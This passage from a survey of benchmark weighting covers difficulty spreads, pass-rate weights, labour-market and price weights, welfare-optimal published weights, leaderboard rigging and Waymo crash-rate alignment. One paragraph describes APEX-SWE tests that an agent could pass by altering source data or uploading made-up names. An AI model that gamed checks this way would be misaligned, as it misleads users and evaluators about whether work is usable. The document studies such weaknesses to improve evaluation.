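Sampling noise adds to the error. With n questions and k independent attempts at each, a second theorem adds √(2 ln(2/δ) / (nk)) to the bound, and the new bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For 30 questions with 32 attempts each, this term is 8.8 points at 95% confidence.

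The theorem is in tension with the way the researchers measure difficulty. In the one-parameter model, a language model with higher ability has a better chance on every question, so it dominates a weaker one and no mix of difficulties can reverse their order. Models A and B swap places as the questions get harder, so they don't fit the one-parameter model. Reversals between real language models are possible only to the extent that their results depart from it.

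Sun and colleagues counted how often the model that was stronger on the whole benchmark did worse on an individual question. This happened in 4% of comparisons on AIME24, which contains competition mathematics problems, and in 26% on MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. Some of these cases are noise, since each model made only four attempts at each MedQA question. Others may reflect a model's knowledge of particular topics, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent.

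### What 25 benchmarks look like

The 25 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, agentic tasks, logic, science, medicine and following instructions. For most of them, the researchers tested 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, chosen to span a public leaderboard. They ran each model on each question 4 to 32 times. For the four agentic benchmarks, they used existing results for 15 to 66 models.

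The difficulty estimates don't depend much on any one model. When the researchers left out each of the 12 models in turn, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. They also tried a form of the theory that lets some questions separate strong from weak models more sharply than others. A standard criterion that penalises extra complexity favoured the simpler form for 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and the more complex fits were unreliable for the other four. Versions with two or three kinds of ability, which let a model be better at some questions and worse at others, mostly failed to give stable estimates. With only 12 models, that is weak evidence that difficulty has only one dimension.

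The target was an even spread of difficulty. The table shows eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Mismatch | Largest gap in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |
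| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (agentic tasks) | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, so their questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the whole scale. Uncertainty in the difficulty estimates typically changes the mismatch by only about 0.01.

The rescaling may explain part of this result. The easiest and hardest questions set the ends of the scale, and a larger benchmark is more likely to include extreme ones. Rescaling then moves the rest closer to the middle. If difficulties were drawn from the same bell curve, a benchmark of 40 questions would have a mismatch of about 0.07, and one of 1,000 questions about 0.13. In the study, all ten benchmarks above the threshold have at least 164 questions, and no benchmark with 50 or fewer has a mismatch above 0.09. Size isn't the whole explanation, because ZebraLogic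 has 1,000 questions and a mismatch of only 0.08.

### Stretches of difficulty with no questions

Some parts of the scale have no questions, so they have zero weight. Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap that covers at least a tenth of the scale. In AIME24, the five largest gaps together cover half the scale.

Developers often use benchmarks like AIME24 to check whether a model is improving during training. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between neighboring questions, there is a worst case in which no test based on the benchmark can detect it, however many times the model answers the questions. If the improvement covers a wider range, at least one question falls inside it, and enough repeated attempts will reveal it.

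The worst case is an improvement that starts and stops abruptly at the edges of a gap. The mismatch theorem rules this out by assuming that differences in performance change gradually. Suppose a model improves by 10 points in the middle of AMC23's largest gap, and the improvement changes by at most 0.2 points per unit of difficulty, as in the example with A and B. The model would then improve by at least 7.8 points on the questions at the edges of the gap.

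The researchers developed BenchFill to fill the gaps. It picks existing questions with difficulties near the middle of a gap and has a language model rewrite them. The models from the original study then answer the new versions, and the program estimates the difficulty of each version from those results while keeping the models' abilities fixed. The next round starts from the versions closest to the target difficulty. A second language model checks the answers during this process, and human experts review the final question.

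Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined length of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Three questions placed exactly at the midpoints of those gaps would have cut it by 35%. Simple rewriting with the same budget cut it by 18%. These figures measure only the gaps, not whether developers would detect more progress in training.

Adding problems to fill gaps also changes the benchmark's weights. The researchers released a version of AIME24 with 50 problems instead of 30, so the original problems now have 60% of the weight. Scores on the new version are therefore not comparable with published scores on the old one.

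### Is an even spread the right target?

Sun and colleagues chose an even spread as the default when nobody knows which difficulties matter, and they support the choice with a theorem. The theorem assumes that one model is better than another by an average of ρ over the whole difficulty scale, but that its advantage could lie anywhere on the scale. Each target mix then has a smallest score gap that it could show. The even spread makes this smallest gap as large as possible, and it is the only mix that does so.

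For example, a model might be 20 points better than another on the easier half of the scale and no better on the harder half. If the weight is spread evenly across the scale, the gap is 10 points, and it would still be 10 if the advantage were in the harder half. If 30% of the weight is on the easier half, the gap is 6 points.

The theorem's conclusion depends largely on its premise that the average to be recovered counts every part of the scale equally. If 70% of the questions in real use came from the harder half, users would care about an average with those weights, and the same argument would favour a 70–30 mix. The theorem shows that an even spread is the safest way to recover an evenly weighted average, but this is not a reason to want that average. Sun and colleagues themselves say that an even spread is not always best and that a target should reflect the intended use when there is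 information about it.

Whether difficulties are evenly spread also depends on the scale. Suppose that difficulties on the item-response scale run from −3 to 3. If they are spread evenly on that scale, 37% of the weight falls on questions that a model of ability 0 fails between a quarter and three quarters of the time. If they are instead spread evenly by how often that model fails them, the share is 55%. Both scales place the questions in the same order, so we can't choose between them using only data on which questions are harder.

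The researchers also tested whether an even spread of question difficulty gives more consistent rankings. They pruned eight mathematics benchmarks, keeping the questions in each that were closest to a set of evenly spaced difficulties. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by average score on the other seven. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Full benchmark | Randomly pruned to the same size | Pruned towards an even spread |
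|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva-Math | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.790 |
| Gaokao2023en | 0.888 | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| MATH-500 | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| AIME24 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| Average of all eight | 0.890 | 0.895 | 0.930 |

Minerva-Math accounts for about 60% of the average gain. Its full version disagreed with the other benchmarks on 18 of the 66 pairs of models, and its pruned version on 11. The correlation didn't change for three of the eight benchmarks.

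This is some evidence that an uneven mix of difficulties can distort a ranking, since random pruning helped much less. But the reference ranking comes from other mathematics benchmarks, which also have uneven mixes. The researchers also estimated the difficulties from the same models whose rankings they compared, so a test on new models would be stronger evidence.

### Setting weights by pass rates

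Some developers give hard items extra weight on purpose. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested AI agents on 12 tasks in running computer systems, such as restoring a database or repairing a storage cluster. They compared 18 configurations, each a combination of a language model and the software that lets it act, with three attempts per task. Most tasks have several checks. If a share p of all attempts passes a check, its weight is

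(1 − p) + 0.1,

and the score for an attempt is the weight of the checks it passes divided by the total. A check that everyone passes therefore has a weight of 0.1, and one that nobody passes has 1.1. These weights apply within a task, and the 12 tasks count equally in the overall score.

In one task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, a server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Strong attempts restored the service and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but failed the other because they left a marker showing that the incident was still open. With equal weights, such an attempt would score 0.93. Almost every attempt failed that check, so it had a heavy weight, and several of the leading configurations averaged only 0.50 on the task.

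The weights separate strong agents well, but they don't measure how much each check matters. A system operator may care far more about a working service than about a leftover marker, yet the check for a working service gets less weight when more agents can restore it.

The weights also depend on which agents take the test. If several weak agents joined and the pass rate on a check fell from 90% to 50%, the check's weight would triple, from 0.2 to 0.6. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They calculated the weights once and froze them, so published scores don't change when new agents join the leaderboard, and scores stay comparable over time. However, the frozen weights still reflect the abilities of the first 18 configurations.

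An even spread of difficulty would reduce the weight on any difficulty level that has many items, hard or easy. Gao and colleagues' formula instead raises the weight of every hard item, even if there are already many like it.

### Do the weights change the ranking?

The weights in InfraBench seem to have had little effect on the order of the agents. If the agents are ranked instead by how often they passed every check in a task, which doesn't depend on the weights, only seven of the 153 pairs of configurations change order and another five tie. The top four stay the same.

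*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It gave 13 models 800 financial tasks that required them to look up data with software tools, and rated each model on nine measures, including its choice of tools, its efficiency and the quality of its final answer. The overall score is the plain average of the nine. The paper also ranked the models after leaving out each measure in turn, weighting four groups of measures equally, or using the median instead of the mean. The same three models stayed at the top, and each alternative ranking ordered at most about one of the 78 pairs of models differently from the original.

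But those alternatives are close to the original weights. Leaving out one measure moves 11% of the weight, and weighting the four groups equally moves 8%. A bank that cared only about the final output might use just the two measures of whether the answer is correct and how good it is, which would move 78% of the weight. GPT-5.4 would then overtake Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is second overall, and tie with Claude Opus 4.6, which is first. The test also changed only the weights on the measures, so it doesn't show what would happen if some kinds of financial task counted more than others.

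*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models on 136 tasks that involve configuring software to run reliably. It reports the share of tasks solved completely and a partial score that weights four stages equally.

| | Tasks solved | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 0.857 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.8% | 0.855 |

The same two models come first and second with or without partial credit, but with it the gap between them almost disappears. Without partial credit, the gap is only three tasks, which Ding and colleagues found too small to separate the models statistically (p = 0.59). Under partial credit, three simple strategies, including one that submitted the files unchanged, had average scores of up to 0.44 despite solving none of the tasks.

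Other evidence suggests that the weights can matter a great deal. Minerva-Math ranked more than a quarter of model pairs differently from the other seven mathematics benchmarks. The LMArena rankings discussed earlier also differed widely between categories.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) tested 36 models from five families for uneven performance within 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into groups of questions that a model treats similarly. They found, for example, that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, so a model that is good at biology can score highly despite being weak in physics or geography.

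Their measure, Harmony, is meant to be high when a model performs equally well on groups of similar size. Let w_i be a group's share of the questions, a_i the model's accuracy on it, and μ the model's overall accuracy. Each group gets a share q_i proportional to

w_i × exp(−((a_i − μ)/h)²),

where h grows with the typical spread of accuracy between the groups. With k groups, Harmony is −Σ q_i log q_i / log k. It equals 1 when all the shares are equal and is close to 0 when one group has nearly everything.

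Three small calculations show what this measure responds to.

| Sizes of the three groups | Accuracy on each group | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72%, 70%, 68% | 0.98 |
| Equal | 90%, 70%, 50% | 0.98 |
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.75 |

The first two rows have the same Harmony, although the accuracy differences are ten times as large in the second, because h grows with those differences. A low value therefore tends to indicate that one group dominates the benchmark, or that a model's accuracy on some group is very different from its accuracy on the others. A high value doesn't guarantee similar accuracy across the groups.

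Uzunoğlu and colleagues also removed between 5% and 50% of the questions from each benchmark, choosing questions that closely resembled others and removing more where Harmony was low. Accuracy changed significantly on the low-Harmony benchmarks but stayed about the same on the others. This shows that scores can depend heavily on the mix of questions. It is weaker evidence that rankings do, because models keep their order if their scores all rise or fall by similar amounts.

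As in the driving example, new weights can reverse an order only if the share of weight they move exceeds the lead divided by the spread of the differences. The published results in FinTrace give very different answers for two pairs of models:

| Pair | Lead with equal weights | Range of the differences on the nine measures | Weight that can move safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.376 | −0.07 to 0.79 | 44% |
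| Claude Sonnet 4.6 over GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | −0.09 to 0.09 | 8% |

The models in the first pair ranked highest and lowest of the 13, and hardly any reasonable user would reverse that order. If a benchmark includes many such pairs, its rankings will be highly correlated under almost any weights. But someone choosing a model is more likely to be comparing two like the second pair, where a modest change in priorities can change which one ranks higher.

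## Agent benchmarks set against the labour market

In the last section, the weights came from the benchmarks' own mix of easy and hard questions. For AI agents, weights can also come from government statistics on how many people do each kind of work and how much they earn. These statistics are relevant because many developers build agents to do or speed up people's jobs. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check 43 agent benchmarks.

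### Matching benchmark tasks to occupations

The 43 benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, such as fixing a program, finding a product on a shopping website or updating a customer's record. The researchers matched tasks to O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each of 1,016 occupations, grouped into 23 job families such as management or legal work. They gave GPT-5 the wording of each task and asked it to name every part of the O*NET classification that the task involved. About 77% of the tasks fell into more than one job family.

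To save money, they did this for only 10,288 of the tasks. They drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added little to the range of work covered. Most large benchmarks contributed 300 tasks to the sample. ColBench, a set of software tasks, has 28% of all the tasks but only 8% of the sample, and WorkArena, a set of office tasks, drops from 23% to 3%. Without this sampling, these two benchmarks would have dominated the results, but the study's percentages now describe the sample and not all 72,342 tasks.

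The paper gives two accounts of how people checked GPT-5's choices. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 tasks and agreed with about 91% of the job classifications. In an appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92%. Either figure is high enough to support the broad findings. But some of the disagreements affect how large computing's share looks. For example, a request to build a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

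The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. Three other job families get very few tasks, although most of their work is digital.

| Job family | Share of benchmark examples | Share of the family's work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |

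The shares of examples are out of 19,179, presumably because a task counts once for each family it matches. The digital shares come from a language model that labelled each occupational task as digital or physical. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%).

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for skills. Benchmark tasks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. These skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, respectively, when each worker's time is divided among skills by their importance to the job. Few benchmark tasks involve dealing with other people, which most jobs require. They attribute both patterns mainly to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify clearly and check automatically.

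### Two agents under three sets of weights

A mismatch this large can put the wrong agent first, depending on how the agents' results differ between kinds of work. The example below uses invented results and shares for two agents and three groups of occupations.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | X minus Y, in points | Share of benchmark | Share of employment | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
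| Computing | 82% | 62% | 20 | 80% | 10% | 14.3% |
| Management | 52% | 40% | 12 | 5% | 30% | 42.9% |
| Office support | 46% | 60% | −14 | 15% | 60% | 42.9% |

The last column assumes that computing and management jobs pay twice as much as office-support jobs. A group's share of the wage bill is then proportional to its employment multiplied by its pay. The three sets of weights give these scores:

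| Weights | Agent X | Agent Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark shares | 75.1 | 60.6 | 14.5 |
| Employment shares | 51.4 | 54.2 | −2.8 |
| Wage-bill shares | 53.7 | 51.7 | 2.0 |

X wins easily with the benchmark's own weights, loses when every worker counts equally, and wins again when every dollar of pay counts equally. The two economic weightings give opposite results, so we can't treat both as right and the benchmark's result as simply wrong.

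The order under wage weights depends on the pay gap. If computing and management jobs pay m times as much as office-support jobs, the difference between the scores is proportional to

(10m × 20) + (30m × 12) − (60 × 14) = 560m − 840,

so X leads when m is greater than 1.5. The order is less sensitive to errors in the benchmark's mix. If the weights move steadily from benchmark shares to employment shares, X stays ahead until computing has dropped from 80% of the weight to about 21%.

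Employment shares suit someone who wants to know how many workers an agent could help. Wage shares are closer to the value of the labour it could do, with pay standing in for the stakes in the formula from the first section. Neither measures harm, since a mistake by a poorly paid pharmacy assistant can do far more harm than the assistant's wages would suggest.

### GDPval: tasks chosen by their economic importance

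Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used economic data to choose the occupations covered by OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, and in each sector looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on tasks that O*NET rates as relevant, important and frequent. This produced 44 occupations with combined wages of about $3 trillion a year.

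People with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. In the 2025 study, the graders rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, as good as or better than the human expert's.

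Wages determined which occupations entered the test but don't otherwise affect the score. Each occupation has five tasks, so an average over tasks gives each of the 44 occupations the same weight, about 2.3%, however many people work in it. An occupation that just missed the selection has no weight.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the occupation's median wage. The values of the 220 published tasks run from about $13 to $4,114, so weighting by value would make the most valuable task count over 300 times as much as the least valuable. This weighting would probably have lowered the models' scores, because models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and got steadily worse as tasks got longer.

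Since the paper breaks down the results by occupation, readers could also reweight them by employment. But with only five tasks per occupation, reweighting would add a lot of noise.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses 220 tasks in its version of the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares pairs of outputs, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1,600. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The ratings compare models with one another, so they aren't comparable to the 47.6% from 2025, which compares a model with human experts.

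### SWE-Lancer: prices as weights

SWE-Lancer, another OpenAI benchmark, uses prices directly as weights. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey of benchmarks and agent systems, describes it as a set of over 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing website Upwork, for which clients had paid more than $1 million in total. In some jobs the agent writes code, which must pass tests that experienced engineers have checked. In others it acts as a manager and chooses among several technical proposals, and its choice counts as correct if it matches the original manager's.

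The benchmark gives two scores for the same work. The share of jobs solved weights all jobs equally, while the share of dollars earned weights each job by its price:

w_i = price_i / Σ price_j.

A $32,000 job, the top of the range, has about 3% of the weight when jobs are weighted by price but only 0.07% when they are weighted equally. Suppose a test has nine small fixes at $200 each and one large feature at $8,200. An agent that completes only the nine fixes solves 90% of the jobs but earns 18% of the money, while one that completes only the large feature solves 10% and earns 82%. The price-weighted score also depends almost entirely on one attempt, since by the formula for effective sample size the ten jobs give about as much information as 1.5 equally weighted ones.

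According to the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.2% of the coding jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs, earning about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the money available. The dollar figure alone doesn't show that the model failed almost three quarters of the coding jobs. These results are from early 2025 and don't indicate what current models can do.

Prices are attractive weights because clients actually paid them, but they reflect how long the work takes and how scarce the skill is, as well as how much the result matters. Weighting by price also can't make up for a narrow choice of jobs. According to Wang and colleagues' mapping, SWE-Lancer covers two of the 23 job families and GDPval covers 11.

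Economic weights are also useful only if success on a task means the work is usable. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined the automatic tests for 25 software tasks in another benchmark, APEX-SWE. In 13 of the tasks, an agent could change the source data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent has to upload a list of users. The six tests check, among other things, that the program runs and that the uploaded file isn't empty, but never compare the file with the original list. An agent that uploaded made-up names would get full credit, whatever the task's weight.

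### Existing jobs, present use or future use

Employment and wages describe the jobs people do now. A benchmark could instead base its weights on what people already ask AI systems to do. OpenAI has published a study of how people use ChatGPT, and Anthropic has analysed millions of conversations with Claude. Wang and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's studies also used O*NET to classify the work, so its categories could be matched to job statistics.

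A company choosing an agent for work it already gives to AI should probably weight test scores by usage records, ideally its own. Employment data would put weight on work the company will never give to AI. General usage studies are less suitable than the company's own records because each AI developer's data describes its own customers, who may have chosen its models for particular strengths.

Usage data also has a bias that job statistics don't, because people tend to stop using AI for things it does badly. Suppose agent Y's users start by giving it work in proportion to the employment shares in the example, so its score is 54.2. They find that it fails at most management tasks and take that work elsewhere. Management's weight drops to zero, and Y's score rises to 60.3 although the agent hasn't improved. The weights accurately reflect use, but a developer who relied on them would see no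 reason to make Y better at management tasks.

Patwardhan and colleagues have another reason to look beyond present AI use, which they regard as a lagging indicator because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They therefore designed GDPval to include kinds of work for which few people use AI yet.

Existing jobs may not predict future use well either. Companies may hand over some kinds of work quickly and keep others for people, and cheap AI could create demand for work that nobody pays for today. No survey can provide the weights for future use, but testers can still check whether the uncertainty affects the choice. In the example, if computing and management keep their ratio of one to three, X leads whenever office support is less than half of the work, so a buyer only needs to forecast whether that share will be above or below half.

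Wang and colleagues accept that programming skill partly carries over to other work, since agents can write software to do tasks in many fields. This could make the heavy focus on programming matter less than the job statistics suggest, but they argue that general programming tests miss much of what is specific to other work.

The reply is stronger as a claim about progress than about rankings. Training on programming may well make every agent better at management tasks, but a programming test ranks agents correctly for management work only if the agent that leads in programming also leads in management. GDPval gives some evidence against assuming this. GPT-5 did best when the finished work was plain text, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other type of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that different file types also tend to come from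 different occupations and tasks, so file type itself may not explain the difference, but the leading agent still changed with the kind of work.

### When developers train towards the score

Published weights can also influence which abilities developers work on, so even weights that match deployment perfectly might steer developers badly. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using economists' mathematical model of employees who divide their effort among several duties. The paper shows when a benchmark's published weights should differ from society's true priorities.

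In their notation, w is the list of society's weights and v is the list of published weights. Here r stands for how much the developer dislikes risk, not for a test result as before. The model has three steps.

1. The benchmark's designer publishes v.
2. The developer decides how much effort to put into each of several activities, such as training on more text or on more example answers. The list of efforts is a, and its cost is ½aᵀCa, where C is a table of costs.
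3. The test results are y = Aa + ε. The table A shows how much each activity raises each result, and ε is random noise whose variances and covariances are in the table Σ. The score is vᵀy, the sum of the results multiplied by their published weights.

The developer wants a high expected score, low costs and little risk, so it maximises

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

The last term doesn't depend on effort, so setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, and therefore a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected results are then Aa = Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Diagonal entries of M are large for results that are easy to improve, and off-diagonal entries are large when the same activity improves both results. The developer's cost of effort is ½vᵀMv.

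Society gains wᵀMv from these results. Haupt and colleagues subtract the cost of the effort and the developer's risk, since both are real costs:

W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv.

This is greatest when Mw − Mv − rΣv = 0, which gives the best weights to publish:

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

With a single task, M is just a number x for how easily the result improves, and Σ is the variance s of the noise. The formula becomes

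v = xw / (x + rs).

The table shows three separate tasks that society values equally, with w = 1 and r = 1.

| Task | Ease of improvement, x | Noise, s | Best published weight, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to improve, little noise | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Easy to improve, more noise | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Hard to improve, more noise | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

These weights don't have to sum to 1, because their size determines how strongly the score rewards effort. If x, w and rs all equal 1, the best weight is 0.5 and the net gain is 0.25. Publishing the true weight of 1 would double the improvement, but the extra effort and risk would reduce the net gain to zero.

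The case against publishing the true weights requires both a risk-averse developer and noisy results. If either is missing, rΣ is zero and v = w is a best choice, even when some tasks are much harder to improve than others. Difficulty justifies a lower weight only in combination with risk, because the developer already takes its own effort into account and puts less into harder improvements, as society would want.

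The formula also makes the argument that programming skill carries over more precise. Suppose society values only management work (w is 0 for programming and 1 for management). Both skills are equally easy to improve (1 on the diagonal of M), and training for one also helps the other (0.5 off the diagonal). Programming results are less noisy, with rΣ equal to 0.25 for programming and 1 for management. The best published weights are then 2/9 for programming and 4/9 for management. Programming gets a third of the total weight, although nobody values it for its own sake, because it is a more reliable way to reward training that also improves management. If the off-diagonal entries were zero, programming would get zero weight.

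### An audit of OLMES questions

Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to the questions in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models. They estimated three things for individual questions:

- **Value to workers.** In an earlier survey, 1,500 workers had said which of their tasks they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model listed the five work activities most relevant to each question, and the researchers combined the workers' answers for those activities.
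- **Cost of improvement.** They compared models with 4 billion parameters that had received different amounts of three kinds of training, and estimated how many dollars of each would raise the chance of a correct answer.
- **Noise.** They compared eight copies of a model with 410 million parameters, which differed only in the random choices made during training.

Weighted by relevance, only 6% of the questions' links to work activities were to activities where workers welcomed both full automation and AI that helps people. Each of the 52 mathematics questions in a sample of 317 scored lower on both measures of value to workers than at least one general-knowledge question. This shows that the mathematics questions rarely involve activities in which workers want more AI, but not that mathematical ability has little value to scientists, customers or anyone else.

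Training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve performance on half the questions. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35%, and more training on ordinary text for 14%. Improving performance on the last group cost a median of 29 times as much as on the first. Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights probably steer developers towards the first group, but in their model this is a problem only if society would want different priorities after counting costs and risk.

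HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, was about three times as noisy as MMLU even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Under the formula, a HellaSwag question should therefore get less weight than an MMLU question that is equally valuable and equally improvable.

The audit stops short of recommending a weight for each question, which would require a value for r and a choice between the two ways of measuring what workers want. The costs and the noise also come from two different families of models, both far smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody knows whether the same questions would be expensive or noisy for a large model.

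### What published weights leave out

Haupt and colleagues' model assumes that the benchmark includes everything society values. Truong, Wang and colleagues drop this assumption in *Strategic Evaluation*. They prove that if a benchmark always uses the same published tasks and leaves out some relevant ones, the developer's best model for the test is, in some cases, not the best for society. Better weights can't fix this, as with snow in the driving example.

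Their solution is to keep the tasks private and score each model on one drawn at random. A developer that doesn't know which tasks the evaluator holds will then train for all the tasks that might come up. This can include tasks that the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer believes that they could be on the test. The loss to society is at most

4B × T,

where B is the largest difference between two models on any task, and T is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of each task. This resembles the earlier limit on the cost of wrong weights, but here the weights that matter are the ones in the developer's mind.

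A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will want to use more than one. But the developer learns what the test is like from every task the evaluator reveals, and over many rounds can specialise in it. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can prevent this only by continuing to add new kinds of task, not just new questions of the same kinds.

### How many datasets it takes to top an average

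Developers can also raise a model's score without usefully improving the model, by training it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They assumed that the model would then answer every question in those datasets correctly and that its other results would not change.

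The easiest way to raise a plain average is to start with the datasets on which the model has the most room to improve. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 57 datasets needs to gain 570 points in total to catch up. Raising its score on one dataset from 50% to 100% adds 50 points, so 12 such datasets are enough.

The researchers did the exact calculation for every model on two public leaderboards. MMLU had 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, had 4,507 models and 24 tasks. The table shows the median number of datasets a model needed.

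| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 16 | 13 |
| Median result | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of datasets against every rival | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate against other models | 44.5 | 22 |

The average win rate is the hardest to manipulate because the size of a lead doesn't affect it. Unlike in a plain average, a perfect score on one dataset can't make up for many narrow losses on others.

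These medians describe typical models, most of which start well behind the leader. Stronger models can reach first place by training on fewer subjects. When models on MMLU are ranked by plain average, 14% could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% when they are ranked by average win rate. Both percentages are very uncertain because they are based on only 22 models.

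Unequal weights can make manipulation easier. The most a developer can gain on a task is its weight multiplied by the room for improvement. In the example with X and Y, computing has 80% of the benchmark's weight and Y gets 62% of those tasks right, so training on the computing tasks alone could gain Y up to 30 points, twice what it needs to overtake X. With GDPval's equal weights, no single occupation could add more than 2.3 points.

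Gordienko and colleagues point out that their assumptions favour the developer. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise results only partly and may harm the model elsewhere, so a real developer would often need more datasets. With average win rates, adding or removing one model can also change the order of two others, as earlier sections described for voting rules. Partly for this reason, the organisers of HELM, a collection of language-model tests, used average scores instead of win rates for a new leaderboard in 2025.

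## Self-driving cars: weights taken from the miles driven

A robotaxi company can measure its deployment weights, at least for the driving done so far, whereas nobody can count in advance how much of each kind of work companies will give to AI agents. Every car records its position, so the company can count the miles driven in each place. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes these miles.

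Researchers mostly use weighted scores to find out whether self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers. The two policies are Waymo's software and the area's human drivers. The test cases are places or times of day, and a policy's result is its number of crashes per million miles, so lower is better. Waymo's overall crash rate weights each place by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, while the human rate for a whole county weights it by the share of human drivers' miles. Waymo's taxis go where the customers are, so the two rates give the same places different weights.

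### Aligning the human crash rate

This invented county has two districts.

| | Downtown | Residential | Overall, with human weights | Overall, with fleet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human miles | 30% | 70% | | |
| Share of fleet miles | 70% | 30% | | |
| Human crashes per million miles | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Fleet crashes per million miles | 6.2 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

Ordinary statistics would show 4.5 for people and 5.0 for the fleet, so the fleet would seem to crash 11% more often, even though it crashes less often in both districts. Dominance guarantees a better score only when both policies have the same weights. With different weights, the policy that does better in every district can still score worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

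Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, recalculate the human rate with the fleet's weights. All of them work at Waymo. They divide each county into cells and compute

B = Σ m_s λ_s / Σ m_s,

where m_s is the fleet's mileage in cell s and λ_s is the human crash rate there. In the example, B is 0.7 × 8.0 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 6.5, and the fleet's rate is 23% lower. B estimates how often people would crash if they drove in the same places as the fleet.

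One could also apply the human weights to the fleet, which compares 3.4 with 4.5. A city would need this second comparison to know what would happen if the software did all the driving. But it requires fleet results from every cell, and by mid-2024 Waymo's cars had covered only parts of the counties around Phoenix and Los Angeles.

### How much the alignment changed

Chen and colleagues used police crash records for 2022, federal estimates of traffic on each road, and 21.9 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2024. Their cells average 1.27 square kilometres. The table shows the aligned human crash rate divided by the ordinary county rate.

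| Type of crash | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that police recorded | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Any injury | 1.38 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
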